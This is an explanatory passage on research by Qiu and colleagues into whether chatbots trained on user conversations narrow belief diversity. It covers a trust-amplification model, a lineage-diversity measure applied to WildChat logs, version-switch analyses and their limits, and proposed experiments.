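If this product is above 1, old evidence gains weight exponentially, and the group becomes certain of a false value. At 1.1, an observation has about 117 times its original weight after 50 round trips. At 1 or below, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Unlike a stuck greedy learner, these people keep receiving accurate data, but they give it too little weight. The result depends on people never noticing the double counting, and Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust a source less when it represents a larger group.

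The researchers then looked for signs of the process in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. They removed conversations that seemed automated, extracted the concepts in users' messages, and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

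Their measure, *lineage diversity*, compares random pairs of concepts. For each pair, let s be the number of concepts on the smallest branch that contains both, and let T be the number in the whole tree. Then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/s) / log T.

The diversity ranges from 0 when all the concepts are identical (s = 1) to 1 when every pair meets only at the root of the tree (s = T). In a tree of a million concepts, a set of messages scores 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts.

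The average in this formula weights repetition heavily. If one pair in 1,000 is identical and all the others meet only at the root, the average of T/s is about 1,001, and the diversity is again about 0.5. A small increase in repeated topics can therefore lower the score a lot, even if most conversations stay as varied. Qiu and colleagues checked their results with other measures of diversity. Most of these results were in the same direction, but some were not statistically significant.

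On the main measure, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence came from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. A regression kink analysis, which looks for a sudden change in a trend's slope and assumes that other influences change smoothly, found that the diversity trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for each user's identity and for time. All six estimates suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not.

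Even a real change at those dates would not establish the full loop. A new version may write differently, refuse different requests or be better at some tasks. Any of these could change what people ask and cause the same drop, even if OpenAI had trained the version without any recent conversations. With only three dates, the timing could also easily be coincidental. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Messages are also an imperfect guide to beliefs. People who ask about fewer moral topics have not necessarily changed their minds about any of them, and beliefs can become less varied without becoming false.

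Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such experiments would test whether the answers influence people, but not whether later models learn from that influence and strengthen it. To test the whole loop, a company could adapt the experiment in which Su and colleagues kept two groups' training data apart. It would train one series of models on its users' conversations and another on data that its chatbots had not influenced, assign users at random to one series or the other, and compare the two groups' beliefs after several rounds.
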